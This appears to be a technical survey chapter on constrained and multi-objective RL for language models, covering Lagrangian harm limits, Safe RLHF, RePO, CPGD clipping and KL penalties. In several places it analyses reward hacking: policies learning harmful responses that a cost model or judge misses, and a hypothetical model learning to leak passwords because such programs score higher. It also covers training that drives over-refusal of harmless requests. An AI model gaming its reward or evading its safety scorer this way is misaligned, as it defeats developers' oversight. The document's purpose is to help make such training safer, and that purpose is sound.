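Weighting the rewards gives developers only indirect control over a model's safety. Someone who gives safety a weight of 0.5 doesn't know in advance how often the trained model will comply with dangerous requests, so they have to train it, test it and try another weight. The alternative is to choose an acceptable level of harm first and adjust the weight automatically during training to meet it.

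### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Suppose $r$ is a reward for helpfulness or accuracy, and the cost $c$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. A developer who accepts a harm rate of at most $d$ wants to solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[r]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

Gradient training can't enforce a limit directly. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a penalty, whose size depends on a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$:

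$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c]-d)$$

The policy update increases $L$. A second update then changes the multiplier according to the harm rate $\hat c$ measured in the latest batch, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat c-d)\big)$$

Suppose the harm rate limit is 5%, the step size is 2 and the multiplier starts at 1.0. If 15% of responses in a batch are harmful, the multiplier rises to $1.0+2\times(0.15-0.05)=1.20$. If 3% of responses in the next batch are harmful, the multiplier falls to $1.20+2\times(0.03-0.05)=1.16$.

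At each step, the policy still trains on a weighted sum, $r-\lambda c$. With a multiplier of 1.16, the penalty for a harmful response is slightly larger than the reward for a correct answer. The method therefore searches for a weight and doesn't make new trade-offs possible. A multiplier that settles above zero means measured harm is at the limit, while one that settles at zero means the policy meets the limit without a penalty. The Lagrangian baseline in Lu and Jiang's comparison applied the same idea to conciseness and clarity. A gated reward also gives safety priority, but it applies to each response separately, whereas this constraint applies to the average across responses.

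### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier depends on harm that the policy has already produced, and the policy needs many updates to adapt to a new multiplier. Suppose measured harm is 15%, 10%, 5% and then 2%. With the same step size, the multiplier goes from 1.0 to 1.20, 1.30, 1.30 and 1.24. It peaks as harm reaches the 5% limit, so the policy keeps moving toward safety and may start refusing harmless requests. The multiplier then falls for as long as harm stays below the limit, so the penalty is at its weakest when harm exceeds the limit again.

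*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with two variables, one that moves to increase their product and one that moves to decrease it. The solution is at zero for both, but the variables circle it. Each pair of simultaneous steps multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, they go around once in about 63 steps and double their distance in about 139. The usual guarantees cover only the average over a run, but developers deploy the last model. The example has no reference penalty, which would damp the circling if the steps were small enough.

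Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. They add one term for the current violation and another for how fast it is changing. If $\delta_t=\hat c_t-d$ is the violation at step $t$, the multiplier becomes

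$$\lambda_t=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_0+K_I\sum_{i\le t}\delta_i+K_P\,\delta_t+K_D(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})\Big)$$

In the first example, where harm fell from 15% to 3%, the ordinary update gave a multiplier of 1.16. With $K_P$ and $K_D$ both set to 1, the current violation adds −0.02 and its change adds −0.12, which brings the multiplier down to 1.02. The penalty therefore weakens sooner, and the policy overshoots less. Stooke and colleagues report better performance and less sensitivity to settings on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that doesn't involve language models.

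The sum of past violations can still grow very large if the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a moving average. This prevents the build-up, but the average fades to zero once the violations stop, and so does the penalty.

Li, Ju and Shroff instead predict the next policy and multiplier and use the predictions to correct the actual updates. They prove that the last policy converges if training can adjust the probability of each response separately. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

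### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and safe responses a negative one.

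PPO then trained the policy on both scores. Dai and colleagues divided the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so a larger multiplier shifts the balance toward safety without making the whole update larger. They also updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\hat c-d)$$

As a side effect, a small multiplier recovers slowly. For the same violation, a multiplier of 0.1 rises about a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1.

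The training had three rounds and started from Alpaca-7B, a model with little safety training. Each round collected new responses and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training data. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also compared responses in pairs, and the model's Elo rating, a score computed from these comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

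Dai and colleagues compared the first round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4 evaluations, very small and very large penalties improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. Safe RLHF's changing multiplier may have helped, for example by letting the policy become safe first and more helpful later. But they tested nothing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed penalty might exist. They also didn't test mathematics or other reasoning.

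Later methods keep the constraint but make it easier to enforce. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) learns directly from ranked pairs and trains two models instead of the three that Safe RLHF needs. SafeDPO turns the constrained problem into supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty, which removes the oscillation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original alternating updates to models that also read images.

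### When an average hides unsafe responses

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average cost instead. But if a policy's response to one prompt has a cost of −3 and its response to another has a cost of +1, the average is −1, which meets a limit of zero even though half of the responses are unsafe.

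Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(0,c)$, so very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. In the example, the costs become 0 and 1 and their average is 0.5, which still shows a violation. RePO trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe, and on helpfulness minus the penalty when it is not. After each batch, the penalty coefficient grows in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

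The table shows their results for two models. The cost model used in training also provided the first two columns of scores. GPT-4 judged responses to a mostly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model (%) | Safe, GPT-4 (%) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
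| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost far below zero, but the cost model still classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to under 9% without making the model less helpful. The Llama results are a better comparison than the Alpaca-7B results, because for Alpaca-7B the team used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released.

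RePO's penalty may work less well than an ordinary multiplier when the cost model makes mistakes. If the cost model keeps flagging a few harmless responses, the average violation never reaches zero and the coefficient rises to its cap. An ordinary multiplier could settle once flagged responses fell below the limit.

Costs of 0 and 1 also prevent very safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, because no response can score below zero. The average cost is then the harm rate, which can be low overall but high on one topic. If a tenth of the prompts concern self-harm and half of the responses to them are harmful, the overall rate is only 5% when every other response is safe. A developer could set a separate limit for each topic, but would need enough prompts on each one to measure its harm rate reliably.

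### Allowing for estimation error

Even a correctly labelled sample gives only an estimate of the harm rate. If 3 of 100 test responses are harmful, the measured rate is 3%, but the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 7.6%. A developer who requires that upper limit to be below 5% would reject the model. With 30 harmful responses in 1,000, the upper limit is about 4%, and the same developer could accept it.

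*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds this kind of test to Safe RLHF. It uses the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns a model only if there is enough evidence that it meets the constraint. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the guarantee as conditional and probabilistic, meaning that the returned model meets the specified limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the developer chooses $\delta$.

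The guarantee holds only if the test prompts resemble those the model will receive after release, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. It also limits only the average cost, with high confidence, so responses on some topics can still be unsafe. RAD, a later method, constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than just the average.

### Constraints in GRPO

GRPO's normalisation can interfere with the multiplier, just as it does with fixed weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reward and costs are summed before normalisation, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the others through the shared standard deviation. Its method normalises each score separately and then applies the multipliers, as GDPO does with its weights.

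They tested it on GSM8K with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The main reward was for short responses, and correctness, format and whole-number answers were constraints. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 |
| GDPO | 62.9 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
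| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 |

At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's responses averaged 127 tokens, compared with 257 for the separately normalised version, so the constraint on correctness stopped the model from trading accuracy for brevity. The comparison doesn't include the models' accuracy before training, so it shows which method preserved accuracy best but not whether training reduced it. The comparison also doesn't include a safety objective.

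Girgis and colleagues tested constraints more closely related to safety in a driving experiment with a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model. They limited collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction to 1% each. On real driving scenes, the overall score rose from 0.651 to 0.774. A reward that dropped to zero after any such violation lowered the score to 0.612, probably because the model learned little from groups in which every attempt failed. The constrained model still left the drivable area in about 7% of the test scenes, so meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it on harder tests.

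In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) limited harm itself. He trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful responses to dangerous requests and 10% on refusals of harmless ones. A separate language model estimated the probabilities of harm and refusal.

With ordinary GRPO, the multiplier had no useful effect. Harm was the only quality scored on dangerous requests, so the reward was $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability of harm, and the factor $1+\lambda$ cancelled completely, like the length weight in groups of wrong answers. The multiplier rose above 3, but 10.2% of responses to held-out attacks were harmful, compared with 8.9% for GRPO without a limit.

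Normalising separately fixed this, but the scorer was also biased. It estimated that the model refused 18% of harmless requests when the real figure was 2%. If a scorer overstates a rate by $b$, the multiplier can settle only when

$$\text{true rate}=d-b$$

The scorer overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the 10% limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the model away from refusing anything, which weakened the limit on harm. Underestimating a rate has the opposite effect. When Han deliberately lowered another scorer's estimates, the harm multiplier fell to zero and the constraint no longer affected training.

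Han corrected the bias by fitting a map from the scorer's probabilities to labelled responses collected during training. A few hundred labels were enough. The results below are averages over three runs.

| Training | Harmful responses to attacks (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limits | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Limits, original estimates | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Limits, corrected estimates | 4.8 | 4.0 |

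The refusal rates come from only 100 prompts, so the increase amounts to about three more refusals. Scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, barely changed. With the other scorer, Han also tried fixed penalties. A penalty of 2, the highest value the multiplier reached in a constrained run, worked about as well as the constraint, but a penalty of 1.42, the multiplier's final value in that run, did no better than no limit. This fits the view that a constraint helps mainly by finding a suitable weight, although the multiplier's final value may not be the right one to use as a fixed penalty.

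Neither study tested whether a limit on harm leaves mathematical accuracy intact, which is the most important question for reasoning models. Girgis and colleagues measured mathematics but not safety, and Han did the reverse. A developer could combine their approaches by maximising helpfulness with one limit on harm and another on wrong answers, but the two limits might conflict, and then both multipliers would keep rising.

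### When the cost model is wrong

A constraint limits only the harm that the cost model detects. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are harmful and the cost model detects four out of five of them, so the measured rate is 16%. Training might reduce the measured rate to 5% and leave the undetected 4% unchanged, for a true rate of 9%. It could also make undetected harmful responses more common, since they avoid the penalty. The multiplier would settle in both cases, and the measurements would not distinguish them.

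Stricter limits and per-response penalties don't correct mistakes in the labels, because they use the same labels. A high-confidence test accounts for the limited number of samples but not for these mistakes. The cost model from Dai and colleagues' final evaluation classified 85.8% of responses correctly, so it got about one in seven wrong.

Han's correction fixes a scorer's average but not its individual mistakes. If the scorer ranks a harmful response as safer than a harmless one, the corrected probabilities can't reverse that order. The average can also drift as the policy changes. Han found that the bias in estimated refusals stayed roughly constant during training but the bias in estimated harm changed, so he used labels from the whole run.

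He also had a person check 200 responses that his evaluation judge, another language model, had labelled. With the sample weighted to represent all the responses, the judge labelled 9.9% harmful and the person 11.2%. But the judge missed 28% of the responses that the person considered harmful, and the person found 19% of the responses it flagged to be acceptable. These two kinds of error mostly cancel in the average, so a multiplier would have responded to this judge's labels almost as it would to accurate ones. A policy trained on the labels could still learn to produce the harmful responses that the judge misses.

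## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

Weights, gates and multipliers determine which responses an update favours. If updates change the policy too fast, they can cause what researchers call training collapse. Rewards that have risen for hundreds of steps drop, sometimes to almost zero, and responses may become very long or almost empty. Developers try to prevent this by limiting how much the policy can change, either in one update or over the whole run.

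### A gap in standard clipping

PPO and GRPO clip the probability ratio $\rho$, but not when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a token from a poor response has an advantage of −1, and updates on other responses in the same batch have made it five times as likely. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, its term in the objective is

$$\min\big(5\times(-1),\ 1.2\times(-1)\big)=-5$$

The minimum is the unclipped value. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, the gradient is five times as large as at a ratio of 1. It correctly pushes the token's probability down, but a few such tokens can dominate the update.

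In *CPGD*, Liu and colleagues attribute many collapses to this factor. They use the logarithm of the ratio instead, which removes the factor because $\nabla\ln\rho=\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$. The table shows the number that multiplies $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ under each objective.

| Ratio | Standard, advantage +1 | Standard, advantage −1 | Logarithm, advantage +1 | Logarithm, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
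| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1 |

Mixed rewards can make the problem worse. In the earlier group of 16 programs, GRPO gave the password-leaking program an advantage of −0.85, while separate normalisation gave it −2.78. At a ratio of 5, the multipliers would be about −4 and −14. A rare safety failure can therefore produce a very large update, even when the safety label is correct.

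### The CPGD objective

CPGD stands for Clipped Policy Gradient Optimization with Policy Drift. For each prompt, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\min\big(A\ln\rho,\ A\,\operatorname{clip}(\ln\rho,\ \ln(1-\varepsilon),\ \ln(1+\varepsilon))\big)\Big]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The advantage $A$ is the response's reward minus the group average, and Liu and colleagues can multiply it by a weight for each prompt. Dividing $A$ by the group's standard deviation gives GRPO's advantage. The first term works like GRPO's clipped term, with $\ln\rho$ in place of $\rho$.

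The last term penalises per-update divergence, with $\alpha$ setting its strength. In practice, the penalty contributes

$$-\alpha\,\min(\rho-1,\ c)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$$

to the update for each token. At a ratio of 1.5, it pushes the token's probability down with a strength of $0.5\alpha$, and at 0.5 it pushes the probability up equally hard. The constant $c$ caps the downward push when the ratio is very large. The penalty stays active after clipping has set the main gradient to zero. This is useful because optimisers such as Adam carry momentum from earlier steps, which can keep moving a token past the clipping limit.

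With only one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and the penalty has no effect, unless the sampling and training software compute different probabilities for the same response.

### Which methods collapsed

Liu and colleagues trained QwenVL2.5-7B, a vision-language model, on 15,616 mathematics problems with images. They sampled 8 responses per problem and left out the reference penalty. GRPO collapsed with or without clipping, and so did REINFORCE++ and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

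GRPO stayed stable with the per-update penalty added. It also stayed stable with the ratio capped at 3 for negative advantages, though tokens above that cap received no gradient. The four versions without a ratio in the main objective were stable too: a plain policy gradient, one with clipping, one with the penalty, and CPGD, which uses both.

However, without clipping, the outputs of both ratio-free versions shrank to trivial text that still earned the format reward, such as just the marker that opens the reasoning. Clipping prevented this even though it affected only about 1% of the ratios.

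The scores in the table come from runs of five training episodes instead of ten. MMK12 is the multiple-choice test that accompanies the training data, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems. The last column is the average over six benchmarks, with each score first divided by the original model's score.

| Training | MMK12 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Relative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 20.2 | 1.00 |
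| RLOO | 61.3 | 19.5 | 1.01 |
| REINFORCE++ | 64.3 | 17.8 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 18.5 | 1.06 |
| Policy gradient | 65.9 | 8.0 | 0.89 |
| Policy gradient + penalty | 67.3 | 7.5 | 0.86 |
| Policy gradient + clipping | 66.2 | 20.8 | 1.11 |
| CPGD | 65.3 | 21.4 | 1.11 |
| CPGD + reference penalty | 65.8 | 21.2 | 1.05 |

The version with the penalty but no clipping did better than CPGD on MMK12, but its OlympiadBench score fell by almost two thirds. A developer who tested only on familiar questions would have thought this run had gone well. Clipping accounted for most of the benefit, since adding the penalty to clipping didn't raise the average score. The penalty made a difference mainly when the ratio was still in the objective, as in GRPO.

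When several rewards are mixed, fast, unconstrained updates can lead a policy to the reward that is easiest to earn before it has learned the harder ones. In this failure, the easiest reward was the one for format. If safety were one of the rewards, the easiest could be the reward for a short refusal, and the training curves might look just as stable. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not train on a safety reward or measure safety.

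### Measuring change by probability instead of ratio

Even when clipping applies, the probability ratio can be a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first token's probability changes by only about 0.01, but its ratio is 100, so the usual clip would stop the rise much earlier. The second token's probability changes by 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the usual clipping range.

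The clip can therefore allow very different changes in the refusal rate, depending on which response was sampled. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses or complies with a harmful request, and it refuses 99% of the time. If a reward mistakenly penalises refusals, training on a sampled refusal can lower the refusal rate to 79% before the clip applies, which raises compliance from 1% to 21%. Training on a sampled compliance can raise compliance only to 1.2%.

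Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, either sample would allow compliance to reach 11%. But DPPO is much looser for rare tokens than a limit of 20% growth per batch. A harmful opening with a probability of 0.0001 could in principle reach 0.1 in a single batch, instead of 38. Qi and colleagues want the probabilities of rare tokens to rise faster because these tokens help the model explore new solutions, but this is a risk if a faulty reward favours the harmful opening.

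DPPO also drops a token from the update once it has gone past the limit, so nothing pulls it back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces this cutoff with a gradual weight. It multiplies an update that moves the token further away by $1-d/\delta$, where $d$ is the change in probability and $\delta$ is the limit. With a limit of 0.2, the weight is 0.5 at a change of 0.1, zero at 0.2 and −0.5 at 0.3, where the negative weight reverses the update. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary KL penalties can work less well because their gradients depend on the ratio. CPGD's penalty has such a gradient, although the cap limits it.

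### Per-update and reference penalties

CPGD's penalty limits sudden changes, while the reference penalty limits the total change over a run.

| | Per-update penalty | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the policy with | The policy that wrote the batch | A fixed starting model |
| Prevents | Sudden jumps | Large accumulated changes |
| Can miss | Small changes that add up | Harmful changes that cost little divergence |
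| Needs a second model | No | Usually |

A limit on each update can't replace the reference penalty, because a hundred acceptable steps can add up to a large change in refusals. The limit still helps when there is a reference penalty, because a penalty weak enough to permit useful learning over thousands of steps may do little to stop one bad step.

Developers originally also used a reference penalty to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this may happen when a policy is trained only to maximise a learned reward. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so its text stays similar to what the reward model can score reliably. This protection matters less when training uses an exact answer check, and the penalty may hold back reasoning.

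Liu and colleagues' results are weak evidence that a reference penalty generally harms reasoning. They report that removing the penalty consistently improves performance, and their relative average rose from 1.05 to 1.11. But nearly all of that difference comes from one of six benchmarks, MathVision, where the score rose from 21.0% to 28.3%. On two of the others, the model trained with the penalty did slightly better.

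Recipes for safety training differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *AUDITPLAN* (2026), in which a model commits to a plan, such as refusing, before it answers, keeps it. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes training with rewards for both safety and mathematics but no KL penalty of either kind, so clipping is the main limit on each update. The mathematics reward is an exact answer check, but the safety reward comes from a guard model that can make mistakes. The usual argument for dropping the penalty therefore applies only to the mathematics reward. One compromise would be to apply the penalty only to prompts scored by a learned model.

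A reference penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. If that model often complies with harmful requests, the trained model must diverge greatly from it on those prompts to learn to refuse them. Niu and colleagues found that a strong penalty protected general abilities but left their models much less safe.

### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reference divergence on a new task predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They repeated the training with dozens of settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained with GRPO forgot much less.

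Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by noting that a task can be solved in many ways. Suppose a model gives one correct solution with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1 and wrong answers otherwise. A policy that always answers correctly and keeps the two solutions in their original proportions gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and its KL divergence from the original policy is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx0.92$. Supervised data that contains only the second solution would pull the model toward a policy that is also always correct but has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with rewards of 0 and 1, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy closest to the original. They call this preference for small changes "RL's Razor".

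They tested the link between divergence and forgetting more thoroughly on a small image classifier. A curve based on divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the final policy matters more than the training algorithm. For the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

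The theorem and the best predictor measure the divergence in opposite directions. The theorem uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as in the example, while the predictor is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The second becomes infinite if the new policy never gives an answer that the original sometimes gave. Both directions predicted forgetting well in the classifier, so the difference may matter little in practice.

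Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their own language models. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and some models with larger divergences forgot less. Neither study tested whether divergence predicts a loss of refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. A model that diverges little during mathematics training has probably kept most of those abilities, but it still needs a separate safety test.

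### Entropy loss

Reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which training makes successful responses more likely, so the policy tries fewer alternatives. The policy then finds fewer new successes, and training reinforces an even narrower set of responses.

Making good responses too rare to sample is a particular problem when the best response has to satisfy several rewards at once. Suppose a model usually refuses borderline requests and gives safe partial help 1% of the time. A group of 16 samples will include at least one partial answer about 15% of the time. If training on refusals reduces the probability of partial help to 0.01%, that chance falls to 0.16%. Partial help may still earn a higher reward, but the policy will almost never produce an example to reinforce.

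Joarder and colleagues show that different rewards can cause different kinds of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with their agreement and confidence rewards, separately and together. With confidence alone, entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60 and responses shrank from about 990 tokens to 100. With agreement alone, entropy and length rose, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. With both rewards, training lasted longer, but accuracy still fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Their training setup included clipping and a reference penalty, which evidently weren't enough to prevent collapse.

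The penalty that kept later runs stable acts on the size of $\ln\rho$. It replaces clipping for unusually likely tokens with high advantages, since reinforcing them reduces entropy most, and for unusually unlikely tokens with low advantages. Surprisingly, coefficients of 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.1 worked about equally well. Either a tiny penalty is enough or something else contributed to the improvement, but it is hard to tell with only one run per setting.

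A model should become more certain as it learns, so falling entropy isn't always a problem. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats falling entropy as collapse only when the reward has also stopped improving. Its remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the collapse, then resume with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. With several rewards, an easy one could keep raising the total after a harder one has stalled, so developers would need to check each reward separately.

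### When sampling and training software disagree

Developers usually sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order calculations differently. The policy being trained then differs slightly from the one that generated the responses.

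*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing ordinary sampling software with a version that matches the training software exactly. With REINFORCE on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the ordinary run's reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. The matched run kept improving and reached 0.753.

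Measured divergence can fail to warn of a problem, as a GRPO experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed. In the ordinary run, where the training software recalculated the old probabilities, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, but the average per-update divergence stayed nearly flat. The mismatch had biased the updates. Limiting the weight of individual tokens and discarding responses with a large total mismatch brought training close to the matched run.

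The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability. They cap this ratio more tightly for tokens that the model is confident about, where the same disagreement changes the ratio less. Their method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

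According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable, and a sudden increase in response length is an early warning. Lowering the learning rate at that point stabilised the runs. Length is a less clear signal with mixed rewards, because a model may also write more as it learns to explain its refusals. The experiments in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* and those by Yu and colleagues used mathematics, so it is still unclear how the mismatch affects a noisy safety reward.

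### Stable training can produce an unsafe policy

A stable update does not guarantee a safe policy. Suppose 1% of a model's programs leak passwords, and those programs score higher on the tests. If their probability rises by 5% with each batch, every ratio is well within the usual clipping range, yet about half of the programs leak after 80 batches, while the reward rises smoothly. Better clipping or more accurate probabilities would only make the model learn to leak passwords more reliably.

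A reference penalty could slow this down, but it penalizes harmful and harmless changes alike. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* says the penalty helps prevent reward hacking and instability, but that training on human feedback still doesn't fully prevent unsafe responses. Liu, Fu and Ho's models, for example, refused fewer harmful requests as their reasoning improved.

Developers who combine CPGD with safety rewards, as in COSMO-RL, therefore still need to test checkpoints on prompts outside the training data, with both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

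## Ordering the training: joint runs, stages and separate models

A developer who wants one model to reason well and respond safely can train on all the rewards in one run, train on them one after another, or train a specialist model for each and combine the specialists. DeepSeek has moved between these designs. Its R1 model went through several stages, and the last one combined accuracy, helpfulness and safety rewards. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, merged reasoning, agent and alignment training into one stage to avoid losing earlier skills while training later ones. For DeepSeek-V4 (2026), the company kept most of that pipeline but replaced the merged stage with distillation, in which one model learns from several specialists.

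### All objectives in one run

In a joint run, every batch contains prompts from several domains, and a prompt's domain determines which reward scores the responses. The developer trains only one model, and prompts for old skills stay in the batches while the model learns new ones, so it is less likely to forget the old skills. But the developer has to run all the reward checks at once and decide how many prompts each domain gets.

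Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony in Diversity*, measured how much a model's performance in one domain drops when it is trained on several domains together. They trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on 20,000 prompts from five domains and compared it with models trained on a single domain. The table gives average scores in percent. The last column shows the joint run with their own method, MCPO, added.

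| Domain | Before training | Joint run | That domain alone | Joint run with MCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.0 | 60.5 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Programming | 19.5 | 29.9 | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| Science | 35.3 | 43.1 | 43.7 | 45.2 |
| Tool use | 47.4 | 56.4 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| Safety | 60.5 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.9 |

The safety score fell by almost nothing in the joint run, while the scores for mathematics, programming and tool use each fell by 4 to 5 points. Some of that drop may not come from interference, because a single-domain run can devote all its training to one kind of problem. The safety score also doesn't show whether the joint model refused more harmless requests.

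Yu, Luo and colleagues looked for the cause in the dot products between the gradients of different prompts. The total effect of other prompts on any one prompt was close to zero, but only because large positive and negative effects cancelled. For example, an algebra problem's gradient might have a dot product of 0.4 with that of a programming problem and −0.4 with that of a safety prompt. These sum to zero, even though the programming update helps with the algebra problem and the safety update hurts. This may partly explain why Lu and Jiang saw interference even though their average cosines were near zero.

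MCPO tries to use both effects. It splits each response at the tokens where the model is most uncertain and estimates the dot product $\kappa$ between the gradients of segments from different prompts. For each segment, it keeps the strongest 20% of the helpful partners, $P$, and the strongest 20% of the harmful ones, $N$. It then adds a loss term to the usual objective:

$$-\ln\frac{\sum_{v\in P}e^{\kappa_v/\tau}}{\sum_{v\in P\cup N}e^{\kappa_v/\tau}}$$

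With one helpful and one harmful partner, the loss is 0.13 when their values of $\kappa/\tau$ are 1 and −1, and 0.60 when they are 0.1 and −0.1. Training therefore favours weights that give helpful pairs a clearly higher $\kappa$ than harmful ones. One version of the term compares segments across domains, and another compares them within a domain.

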